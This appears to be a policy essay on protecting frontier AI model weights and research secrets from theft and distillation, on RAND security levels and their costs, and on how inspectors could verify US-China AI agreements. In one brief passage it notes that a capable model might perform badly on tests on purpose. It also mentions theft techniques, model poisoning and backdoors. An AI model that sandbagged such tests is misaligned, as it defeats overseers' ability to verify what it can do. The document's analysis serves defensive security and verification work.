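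Even if China's government is sincere about safety, it might let its companies distil American models, because distillation saves them money and they may see nothing dangerous in it. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If a Chinese company publishes such a model, anyone can use it. Both governments would benefit from stopping this, but guarding American weights would not help.

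### Why research secrets leak more easily than weights

Algorithmic insights are worth stealing because they let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A developer that acquired a year of new insights could therefore match the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

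A company cannot keep its insights only on a few guarded servers, because many engineers need to know them to use them. The most valuable insights are often no harder to pass on than the rest. Participants in RAND's workshop, which drew on 20 experts, thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the network design used in most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

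Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal insights. Six are not in RAND's work on weights, including drawing an employee into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Others, such as hidden microphones, matter much more for insights than for weights. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Companies can also reveal secrets by accident. Lohn noted that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 exposed a feature meant to poison models built to copy its product, so anyone who read the code could learn how the defence worked.

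The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person knows only the parts they need. RAND's levels make the divisions stricter step by step:

| Level for insights | How the company divides its research |
|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and monitoring of what passes between them |
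| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, and limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments, and all work takes place at approved sites |

The upper levels are more disruptive than the equivalent levels for weights because they restrict ordinary conversation among researchers. Level 2 costs little and would be worth having whatever China wanted. At every level, people who change jobs still take what they know with them.

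Protecting a model's weights also helps protect the research insights behind them, because someone who steals the weights can study the file and learn some of the techniques used to build the model. RAND therefore treats security for insights as an addition to security for weights. A company that spent its whole security budget on keeping its research secret and left the weights exposed would also be exposing some of its techniques.

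A thief also needs chips, data and good engineers to turn an insight into a model. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at about 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. At RAND's rate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, so about 19 months of exclusive insights would make up for that difference. Chinese researchers already know or rediscover many of the same things, so stealing everything an American company had learned in 19 months would gain them less than 19 months of progress. But an insight can help with several generations of models.

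### What a thief still gains

The sceptic's argument is strongest for models already on sale, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. If companies increasingly keep their best models for their own research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, distillers will have to work from older models, and theft will be the quickest way to get the newest ones.

Theft would also make distillation easier. A company with a stolen copy can ask it as many questions as its chips allow, read all of the model's reasoning and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The developer can't cut off the company's access or feed it deliberately corrupted answers. As defences on ordinary accounts improve, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

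A lead of a few months may become more valuable if AI starts to speed up AI research. Suppose an American company finishes a model that triples the pace of its research, while its Chinese rival is seven months behind. If the company prevents theft, it will have made 21 months of progress at the old pace by the time the rival has a comparable model. If the rival steals the model on the first day and uses it equally well, it keeps up throughout.

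A shortage of chips would limit what China gained from a stolen model. If both countries ran the model on the same share of their high-end chips, the United States could run 5.3 copies for every Chinese copy and would have more chips left over for experiments. If the stolen model therefore only doubled China's pace, China would make 14 months of progress in seven months and trail the United States by seven months. The theft would still have erased two-thirds of the lead the United States would otherwise have had.

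This reply has weak points. Chinese developers may get some of the same acceleration from their own models. CNAS reports that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The chip shortage may also ease. Just Security reports a US official's claim that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies also use data centres in Southeast Asia. The reply also depends on the race argument, so it is much weaker if China would keep an agreement to go slowly.

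Apart from any race, a lead of a few months can also give defenders time to repair software. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. People who find a flaw typically give the software's maker 90 days before making it public, and Lohn suggested that makers might need longer now that they face so many flaws. A lead of six or seven months would leave time for much of this work. If a gang stole the model in the first week, it could start looking for the same flaws before they were repaired, which would put both American and Chinese hospitals at risk.

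A shortage of chips gives little protection against misuse that needs only a few copies of a model. Automating AI research takes thousands of copies, but breaking into a company or getting advice on a pathogen may take only one. The shortage therefore reduces the damage most if China is a hostile racer, and least when the weights reach criminals or terrorists, who are a threat whatever China intends. Against them, the value of guarding the weights depends on how soon someone publishes a model with the same dangerous skill. A published model that matches the stolen one at programming may still be well behind it in biology, so the stolen model's average lead over published ones is a poor guide to how long that will take.

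### Which protections cover which route

A company can choose many of its protections so that they help with more than one of these routes.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Leaks of insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Strong protection | Almost none | None |
| Software that lets staff use weights but not copy them | Strong protection | None | None |
| Secure laptops, accounts and suppliers | Helps | Helps | Helps a little, by making logins harder to steal |
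| Staff vetting and an insider-threat programme | Helps | Helps | None |
| Dividing research into compartments | Helps a little | Strong protection | None |
| Customer checks and monitoring of accounts | None | None | Helps |
| Hiding reasoning and altering answers | None | Helps a little | Helps |
| Keeping a model in-house | None | Helps a little | Prevents it for outsiders |
| Limits on chip exports | Reduce what a thief can do | Reduce what a thief can do | Reduce how much a distiller can use |

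Secure laptops, careful suppliers and an insider-threat programme protect both weights and insights, so they remain useful even if the sceptic is right that weights alone hardly matter. These measures come mostly from the lower levels of RAND's scale. The limits on outgoing data that distinguish the upper levels protect almost nothing but the weights. Those limits may not be worth much delay to legitimate work for a model that a company already sells and that competitors will match in six months. They are worth far more for a model that the company keeps to itself, because theft may be the only quick way for anyone else to get it.

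## Whether agreement with China would need secure weights

If China sincerely wants to limit catastrophic risk, most of the race argument no longer applies, and there is much less reason to pay for SL4 or SL5. But the two governments would then have something to agree on, and each would want evidence that the other was complying. Secure weights would probably matter for verifying an agreement on how models may be used, because nobody can check the use of a copy that nobody knows about. The evidence needed for some other agreements has nothing to do with model weights.

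### Which agreements depend on the weights

| What the two sides agree | What each has to check | Whether stray copies matter |
|---|---|---|
| To warn each other of serious incidents | Very little | A theft might itself be an incident |
| To exchange methods of testing models | Nothing | No |
| To keep humans in charge of military decisions | How the other side's armed forces decide | Hardly |
| To train no model above a certain size | Where the AI chips are and what they compute | Somewhat, since a thief gets a large model without training it |
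| To limit what finished models may do | Every running copy | Yes |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China might check on each other, assuming that either might cheat with all the resources of a state. (Thiergart is also the first author of the draft SL5 standard.) They argue that a limit on how a model is used can be verified only if inspectors know of every running copy and every known copy runs under the agreed controls, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

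The first condition is easier to meet by making sure that no unknown copies exist than by searching for them. Governments can often tell when a rival uses a powerful model across its economy, but Scher and Thiergart warn that use in hacking or AI research may be hard to detect. If the weights have never left one guarded data centre, inspectors only have to watch that data centre. An AI company may want this arrangement anyway to prevent theft. An agreement would also require that the other government can confirm the security works, and that the security holds even against the company that owns the model.

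Scher and Thiergart judged a few monitored sites the most promising choice, but they also considered some alternatives. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could unlock them, but those chips may not be secure enough. It could run one small part of the model in a monitored centre and the rest anywhere, so that no copy would work without the centre, but a party that cheated might be able to reproduce the missing part. Governments could also control nearly all the world's AI chips and restrict what they run, but complete control would be very hard to achieve.

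They also describe a situation in which no agreement would be necessary. If chip export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least in the short term. Secure weights would therefore be useful whether talks with China succeeded or failed, as a no-regret measure should be.

### Three ways for a copy to get loose

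Suppose the two governments agree to limit automated hacking (the numbers here are invented). Each may run up to 100 copies of its best model to find software flaws for developers to fix, and neither may use the model to attack anyone. If each copy needs 24 chips, each country can keep all 2,400 chips in one hall, where inspectors from the other country watch what the model does.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limits on AI, and a criminal gang steals the weights of an American model and runs ten copies on rented chips. The Americans are still within their limit, as inspectors confirm, but an attack by the model shuts down a Chinese hospital. Beijing has to decide whether a thief was responsible or the Americans kept a secret copy. Suppose it had estimated the yearly chance of American cheating at 2% and of theft at 8%, and the two would look the same from outside. Ignoring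 the small chance that both happened, the odds are four to one that a thief was responsible. If better security had cut the chance of theft to 0.5%, the odds would be four to one that the Americans had cheated.

Weak security therefore lets a government that breaks the agreement plausibly blame criminals for any stray copy of the weights, which makes inspections a much weaker deterrent. Strong security removes that excuse, but it also makes an honest government harder to believe on the rare occasion when a theft succeeds. That government would need to report the theft before the copy turned up in an attack.

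The thief might instead be one of the two parties. China's leaders could be sincere while a Chinese intelligence service stole the American weights and ran them at an undeclared site. Inspectors at the declared Chinese site would count copies of the Chinese model and find nothing wrong. Securing the American weights would help China's leaders in this case, because it would stop their own spies from breaking an agreement the leaders meant to keep.

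An American company, or an agency with access to its systems, might also make the extra copy itself and move it to an unlisted building. RAND's levels measure protection against outsiders and disloyal employees, not against the company, so reaching SL5 would not alone satisfy a Chinese inspector. An agreement would need most of what SL5 provides and a way for foreigners to check it, and nobody has yet designed such a check in detail.

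### Letting inspectors in

To confirm that no copy of the weights has left a building, an inspector needs access to the cables, the equipment at the boundary, the logs or the staff. Some of the techniques on RAND's list, such as tampering with equipment or reading faint signals from computers, are much easier from inside. An inspector from either country might also work for its intelligence service. Even an honest inspector would learn how the defences were laid out.

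Scher and Thiergart think giving inspectors access can often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. But much of what a company spends on SL5 goes toward keeping people out. Building AI data centres away from military sites and ordinary computing could reduce this conflict, because inspectors would see less that is unrelated to the agreement. The other proposals are meant to let inspectors confirm that the rule is being kept without learning anything else.

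One of the simplest methods is a slow connection that an inspector can examine. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text of questions and answers, so the group can serve users, but not the far larger amount of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology. An inspector would need access to the hardware but not to any code.

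The proposed slow link is meant to prevent large training runs. The draft SL5 standard uses a similar limit to make weights slow to copy out, so one device might both protect the model and give foreign inspectors something to verify. The inspectors would still need cameras or repeat visits to be sure that nobody had added a cable or walked out with a disk.

Trusted hardware could show that the model in daily use is the one that inspectors tested. The model runs in a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and signs it with a secret key. An inspector compares the hash from the test with the hash from daily use without seeing the weights, and the test questions stay hidden from the developer.

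The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key, because they can then forge the signature. In 2024 Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. The SL5 draft found that a later generation of Nvidia chips still fell short. Even with better engineering, the scheme would face a political difficulty, because China would have to believe that no American agency knew the keys in American chips, and the United States would have to believe that no Chinese agency knew the keys in Chinese ones.

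A data centre could also keep a record of everything its chips do and let inspectors re-run some of the jobs to check the results. If 100 of 10,000 entries were false, re-running 200 chosen at random would give about an 87% chance of catching at least one. Re-running a job requires the code and often the weights, so it would have to happen in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

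Registers like this are better suited to limits on training than to limits on use. Suppose a company can account for 95% of the time on 100,000 chips. The unexplained 5% equals 5,000 chips working full time. That may be too few for a forbidden training run, but it could run about 208 copies of a 24-chip model, twice the limit in the hacking example. Those copies could run only if the weights could reach the spare chips, so the inspectors would again be relying on security.

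The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how ready the main methods were in late 2024. One method, often called FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to monitor or restrict the chip's work. Both are enclosed in a case that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What it depends on | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | How many chips there are and whether they stay put | Access to the sites | Usable at once |
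| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | What staff are willing to tell | Safety for people who talk | Under a year |
| Slow links around groups of chips | That the group can't join a large training run | Access to hardware | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Comparing hashes in trusted hardware | That two models are identical | Chips that resist physical attack | One to four years |
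| FlexHEG | That a chip is doing its declared work | A tamper-proof case | Under two years to design and test one version |
| An AI system that both sides trust to inspect | Only the final result | An AI that neither side can corrupt | One to four years |
| Re-running samples of work | That the register is honest | A data centre that both sides trust | Needs an early start |

Two years later, the harder methods still needed work. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked protected processing of weights and code fourth in importance among AI security projects, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Neither was among the six projects they considered most cost-effective. An agreement signed in 2026 or 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and interviews, which reveal the most information.

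Even with a perfect inspection system, tests might not show what a model can do. A developer could make the model perform badly on purpose, or a capable model might do so by itself. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for very advanced systems.

Their list of substitutes for missing technology also includes espionage, since a government could steal the other side's model and test it. Securing American weights would deny China this crude check, so a sincere China would be easier to reassure if the United States offered inspections first.

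### Whether to help Chinese laboratories with security

Under an agreement that limited both countries' models, the United States would depend on Chinese security as well as its own. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1% for the American model and 10% for the Chinese one. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is then 10.9%. Halving the American risk reduces this to about 10.5%, while halving the Chinese risk reduces it to about 6%. If the Chinese model is dangerous enough to need limits, the United States may reduce the danger more by spending on security at a Chinese data centre than at an American one.

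Much of the advice on protecting weights is already public and available in China, including RAND's lists of measures, the draft SL5 standard and the US government's catalogue of security controls. Most of what remains to share is unpublished, such as details of attacks on American companies, flaws in particular chips and the results of break-in tests, and it would also help an attacker. American intelligence agencies may also be using some of the same flaws to watch Chinese laboratories, and they would lose some of that access whenever a laboratory fixed one.

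Export policy also limits which protections a Chinese laboratory could use. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and in mid-November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to chips rented abroad. A Chinese laboratory therefore could not use a protection that exists only in newer American chips unless Washington made an exception or Chinese chipmakers built their own version. Procedures such as a two-person rule, a short access list and a slow outgoing connection are easier to adopt because they work with any chip.

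In a Cold War precedent, the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons in the early 1960s with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. American officials described the idea openly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would lock up its own weapons, since a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders. In the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, each government agreed to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", and to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The agreement gave neither side a right to inspect the other's locks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for better protection of nuclear weapons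 and materials in Russia.

Part of the nuclear precedent applies to AI. Engineers could explain the lock on a nuclear warhead without revealing how the warhead worked, and they can explain a limit on outgoing data without revealing anything about the model it protects. An agreement like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1971, in which each side safeguarded its own weapons and promised to warn the other if something went wrong, would also be far easier to reach than a system of inspections.

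Stealing weights differs from stealing a warhead because copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. A stolen warhead also still has its lock, whereas stolen weights will run on any suitable chips. Encrypting the weights for particular chips would be the nearest equivalent to a lock, but it has the weakness already mentioned. The commercial interests are different too, because companies may give weights away to win customers, and the Soviet Union had no such reason to give away warheads.

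### Chinese commitments and free models

Chinese policy recognises the theft of weights as a risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, mentions the theft of a model's parameters (its weights) and links it to the loss of intellectual property and business secrets. That is a sound commercial reason to guard a model, but it is different from the fear that a terrorist might get it.

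One Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), has made a more specific promise. It was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but they did not have to reach any particular level of security or let a foreign government check it. Z.AI is also one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. If the accusation is right, a company can be willing to protect its own models and still distill those of other companies.

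The word "unreleased" matters in China because leading companies there often publish their weights. A company about to publish a model has reason to guard it only for the few weeks before release. A rule that confined weights to a few monitored sites would suit American companies that already sell access from their own machines, but it would stop many Chinese companies from finding users by publishing their weights. Chinese officials could easily see the rule as a commercial demand presented as a safety measure. An agreement would have a better chance if it covered only models that failed an agreed test for dangerous skills and left companies free to publish the rest.

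Securing American model weights could also support an agreed limit on a dangerous capability only until a Chinese company published a model that had it. Washington would therefore most need a sincere China to promise to keep the most dangerous models unpublished, and would have to hold American companies to the same rule.

A Chinese promise not to release the weights of dangerous models would be unusually easy to check. Anyone can download a published model, so violations could be detected without inspections in China. Chinese companies would lose users by keeping the promise, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than an agreement to keep talking. They would also have a lasting reason to protect their weights, since a dangerous model they couldn't publish would remain worth stealing.

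### What the two governments have discussed

The official talks have not got as far as limits on models. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new AI safety talks. The first took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men oversee economic policy, which may be one reason protecting laboratories has received so little attention.

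Trump and Xi then approved the dialogue and the incident channel at their September summit in Washington. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange testing methods, which involves much less than testing each other's models and can be done without either country moving its weights.

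The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

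Weight security does not appear on any published agenda. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed hacking, biological weapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance. Bessent said that even the spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, were not discussed when Trump met Xi. Weight security could still come up through the incident channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the agreed text would define an "incident" and whether a stolen model would count as one.

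In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggested using the channel if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. A theft would not meet either test until somebody used the stolen model, and a warning would then come too late to clear an honest victim of suspicion. Adding stolen models to the list of incidents that call for a warning would take little effort and would not require inspectors.

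A channel for the two governments to report stolen models to each other would require companies to admit thefts. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on when to share those reports. A company might also hesitate to let Beijing know that its defences had failed and one of its most dangerous models had been stolen. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A notice could describe what the stolen model can do without saying how the thief got in.

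Few observers expect anything more ambitious soon. Chan called a grand bargain or arms control treaty on AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations would allow. In Shenzhen, Trump again rejected "any form of globalist regulation". But Chan also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. If so, a theft that erased the lead could make Washington less willing to negotiate.

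Even a small chance of agreement could justify substantial security. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working limit on dangerous uses would be worth $50 billion a year to the United States, and that secure weights raised the chance of reaching it by two percentage points. The benefit to cooperation, *K* in the earlier formula, would be $1 billion a year, enough to pay for the whole security package even if it prevented no thefts. The extra one in 10,000 chance of war considered earlier would cancel that benefit exactly, so whether *K* is positive or negative depends heavily on whether China sees secure laboratories as something it can inspect or as a threat aimed at it.

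Scher and Thiergart say that work on protecting weights, building trusted data centres and registering chips has to start early. A company planning an SL5 building today could leave space at the building's boundary for equipment that a foreign inspector might later examine. Including that space in the design would probably cost little, while adding it to a finished building would cost much more.

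## What security costs in money and research speed

The worked examples so far have assumed that a package of extra security costs a round $1 billion a year. The true figure depends on how secure a company already is, how far up RAND's scale it wants to go and how much the added security slows its researchers. Buildings and guards are fairly easy to price, but lost research time is harder to price and may well cost more.

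### Where the companies stand

A company's actual security can differ from what it has publicly promised. Many promises take effect only once testing shows that a model is dangerous enough, and the only good way to measure a company's security is to have skilled people try to break in. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the promises and informed guesses.

In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were far behind. She said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, which SL2 forbids. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the companies at roughly SL3. The companies may have improved in the meantime, or the two estimates may only reflect different judgments. Neither estimate is based on a published test of any company's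 defences.

An incident in April 2026 is also a reason for caution about the later estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that unauthorised users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the model's limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover contractors too.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. The policies vary a good deal in how much security they promise. One requires at least the goals of SL3, and more for riskier models. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, apparently from 2025, Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone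 cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have promised more since.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The new policy also turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still opens with recommendations for the industry before turning to the company's own plans.

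In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the mention of SL4 and the requirement to guard against insiders. He objected that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, then anything less at Anthropic is insufficient by the company's own account. His logic seems right, though a company can sincerely believe a rule is necessary and still be unable to afford to follow it alone.

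### What each step adds

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice and cost little. Staff start to notice the restrictions at level 3, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report on research secrets, although defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already work under such restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation operates.

The table lists some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each step, with a rough judgement of how each measure affects research. A company that wanted to protect only its weights could skip some of them.

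| Step | What staff would notice | Likely effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| To level 2 | An approved list of browser extensions, managed phones, training | Almost none |
| To level 3 | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research, checks on outside software, temporary access to sensitive systems | Small delays, mostly while waiting for permission |
| To level 4 | Isolated networks, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, remote work only from approved places, hardware replaced often | Large for anyone who works on the protected projects |
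| To level 5 | No remote work on the protected research, no moving between the most secret projects, possibly living quarters on site | Severe |

The ban on outside coding assistants would hurt some companies much more than others. Google and Microsoft claimed in 2025 that AI already wrote as much as 30% of their code. A frontier company would lose little because it can run its own model inside the secure network. A smaller developer that rents a competitor's assistant would have to make do with an open-weight model or work without an assistant.

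At level 5, RAND's experts would allow no exceptions to the strict rules, even when engineers urgently need to fix a system that is down. A company that sells a model to millions of customers could hardly run its public service under those rules.

The experts disagreed about whether the upper security levels are worth having. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they differed on whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it. Several people from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential for defending against a state.

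Thiergart, who has good reason to favour SL5, said in her 2025 talk that dividing information as extremely as secret government programmes typically do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company. She also doubted that frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

### Which measures slow experiments

The draft SL5 standard tries to limit the heaviest burden to a small part of the company. Only systems that handle the weights directly must be inside the weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues surround the enclaves with a larger research network, also isolated from the outside world, where people and AI models can try out code that hasn't been fully reviewed. Experiments that an AI model writes for itself would run there, in confined machines with few privileges.

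Some security measures would hardly slow researchers down. Data leaving an enclave could be limited to one megabit per second and still include a lot of text, because text takes up very little space. At about four characters per token, such a link could carry some 31,000 tokens a second, enough to serve around 600 people at 50 tokens a second each. Locked doors, vetted suppliers and shielded walls make the building more expensive but mostly don't interfere with experiments.

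Inside the enclaves, however, the draft forbids the interactive work researchers are used to, in which they change a line of code, run it and look at the result. If the required testing and signing of code adds two hours to every run, a week-long training run takes about 1% longer, but a ten-minute check takes thirteen times as long. A researcher who used to make twenty such checks a day would make three or four.

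Secure hardware also makes debugging harder. In its paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that the protected part of a processor turns off debugging tools such as breakpoints, which pause a program so that an engineer can inspect it. These tools would also let a spy watch the weights being used. Engineers could do most of their debugging outside the protected hardware, on a model not worth stealing, but some faults appear only at full scale.

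Safety research also suffers. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal calculations to work out what it is doing, need direct access to the weights. Under the draft, they would work inside the enclaves with everyone else who needs it. Slowing their work would be a loss whatever China intended, and a sincere China would have as much reason to regret it as the United States.

New data also arrives more slowly. The draft requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material designed to corrupt a model, and people must review whatever the automatic filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing filter is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Screening would therefore delay the company's data without fully protecting its models.

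There seems to be no published measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 slows research, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose work inside an enclave takes twice as long as it used to and work outside is unaffected. Multiplying research speed by the chance of avoiding theft, as before, shows how much security would have to reduce the chance of theft to make up for the slowdown.

| Share of research done in the enclave | Research speed | If the chance of theft was 30%, security must cut it to | If it was 10%, to |
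|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 23% | 1% |
| 25% | 80% | 12.5% | Not worthwhile even at zero |
| 50% | 67% | Not worthwhile even at zero | Not worthwhile even at zero |

The design of the network therefore matters as much as the strictness of the rules. By this calculation, a company that thinks theft is likely has a fair case for SL5 if it can keep nine-tenths of its research outside the enclaves, but not if it has to bring half inside. The calculation covers only progress in a race and leaves out any harm a thief might do with the model.

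The calculation also assumes that research speed is worth as much when there is no race. If China were sincere and both countries had agreed to go slowly, security would benefit the United States less, but losing 9% of research speed would also matter less, since much of the point of the speed was to stay ahead. The loss would still do some harm, because slower research also delays new medicines and other useful products, and a company would still fall behind any American competitor that had not accepted the same rules.

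### The price of a secure data centre

The best available cost figures are the RAND estimates that Fist and colleagues cite: $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) describes the kind of building they have in mind, an SL5 facility that runs finished models and does no training.

RAND's design divides the computers into strictly separated zones and joins them with data diodes, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the design of the most sensitive parts works as it should. The design leaves out every feature the facility can do without, because each one gives an attacker another thing to exploit.

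In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, perhaps for five years. Two years later, it said that this kind of facility can be built "using proven technologies". The change is smaller than it looks, because the new design gets its security partly by limiting connections, keeping its software fixed and letting few people enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. These restrictions may also explain why RAND accepts chips already on sale, while Thiergart and colleagues, who want a network where people can do research, consider them inadequate.

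In a passage quoted by Fist and colleagues, RAND's team also claims "high confidence" that such a building could keep weights and other data safe for five years. This is the designers' opinion, and no attack on the building had yet tested it.

Fist and colleagues say that a full rack of the latest AI hardware can cost over $3 million. Spending all $345 million on these racks would buy at most 115 of them, or about 8,300 chips at 72 to a rack. The facility would hold fewer because the money must also cover the building and its defences. But it could hold more if companies donated the chips, as Fist and colleagues suggest, and RAND's estimate excluded them.

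This is a trivial sum for the largest technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, and RAND's enterprise-scale facility would cost between 0.04% and 0.05% of that. The sum is much larger relative to a government agency's budget. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre $84 million a year, and the facility would use up three or four years of that funding.

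The figure of a twentieth of a percent covers only one building, so it can't be taken as the cost of SL5. The building protects only the models inside it, and the same weights may be in use in many others. In 2024, RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. RAND's new facility suits only some kinds of use. Fist and colleagues also note that leading companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers, and the facility could not take over that training.

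Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Thirty billion would be about 4% of the four companies' investment for 2026 and roughly a hundred times the cost of RAND's enterprise-scale building.

If a tenth of that $725 billion goes on data centres that will hold weights worth stealing, and strong security adds 10% to their price, the extra cost is $7.25 billion a year. If that bought only the same reduction in risk as the earlier $1 billion package, and China were no threat, the break-even loss from a theft by others would rise from $50 billion to over $360 billion. Very few people who expect China to be sincere would put the loss that high, unless they had a pandemic in mind.

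Security may cost more through delay than through construction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or taxes. It estimated that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size and time, a month's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost over $400 million, more than RAND's enterprise-scale building. Vetting every supplier or waiting for specially built equipment could easily take a month.

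Much of that delay is avoidable. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the think tank where Covino and Delaney work, argues that security is simpler and cheaper when companies design it in from the start. The draft SL5 standard also lets a company choose how much of the US government's rulebook for secret facilities to follow. A company that fears only the theft of weights needs to follow less of it than one that also fears sabotage or the loss of research secrets. Following less of the rulebook is cheaper, and it also looks less like preparation for a fight to a rival worried about losing its ability to sabotage.

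People are the other large expense. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. If each costs the company $1 million a year, which is a guess, the total is $150 million a year, or three to four times the cost of RAND's proof of concept. The real loss is whatever those engineers would otherwise have built. But only part of their work is meant to prevent theft, by China or anyone else, and customers benefit directly from a service that fails less often.

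### Why companies may spend too little

AI companies have a strong motive to guard their weights, but much of the harm from a security failure would fall on others. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government hiding a back door in a model for use in a future war. The back door would not affect the developer's profits as long as peace lasted.

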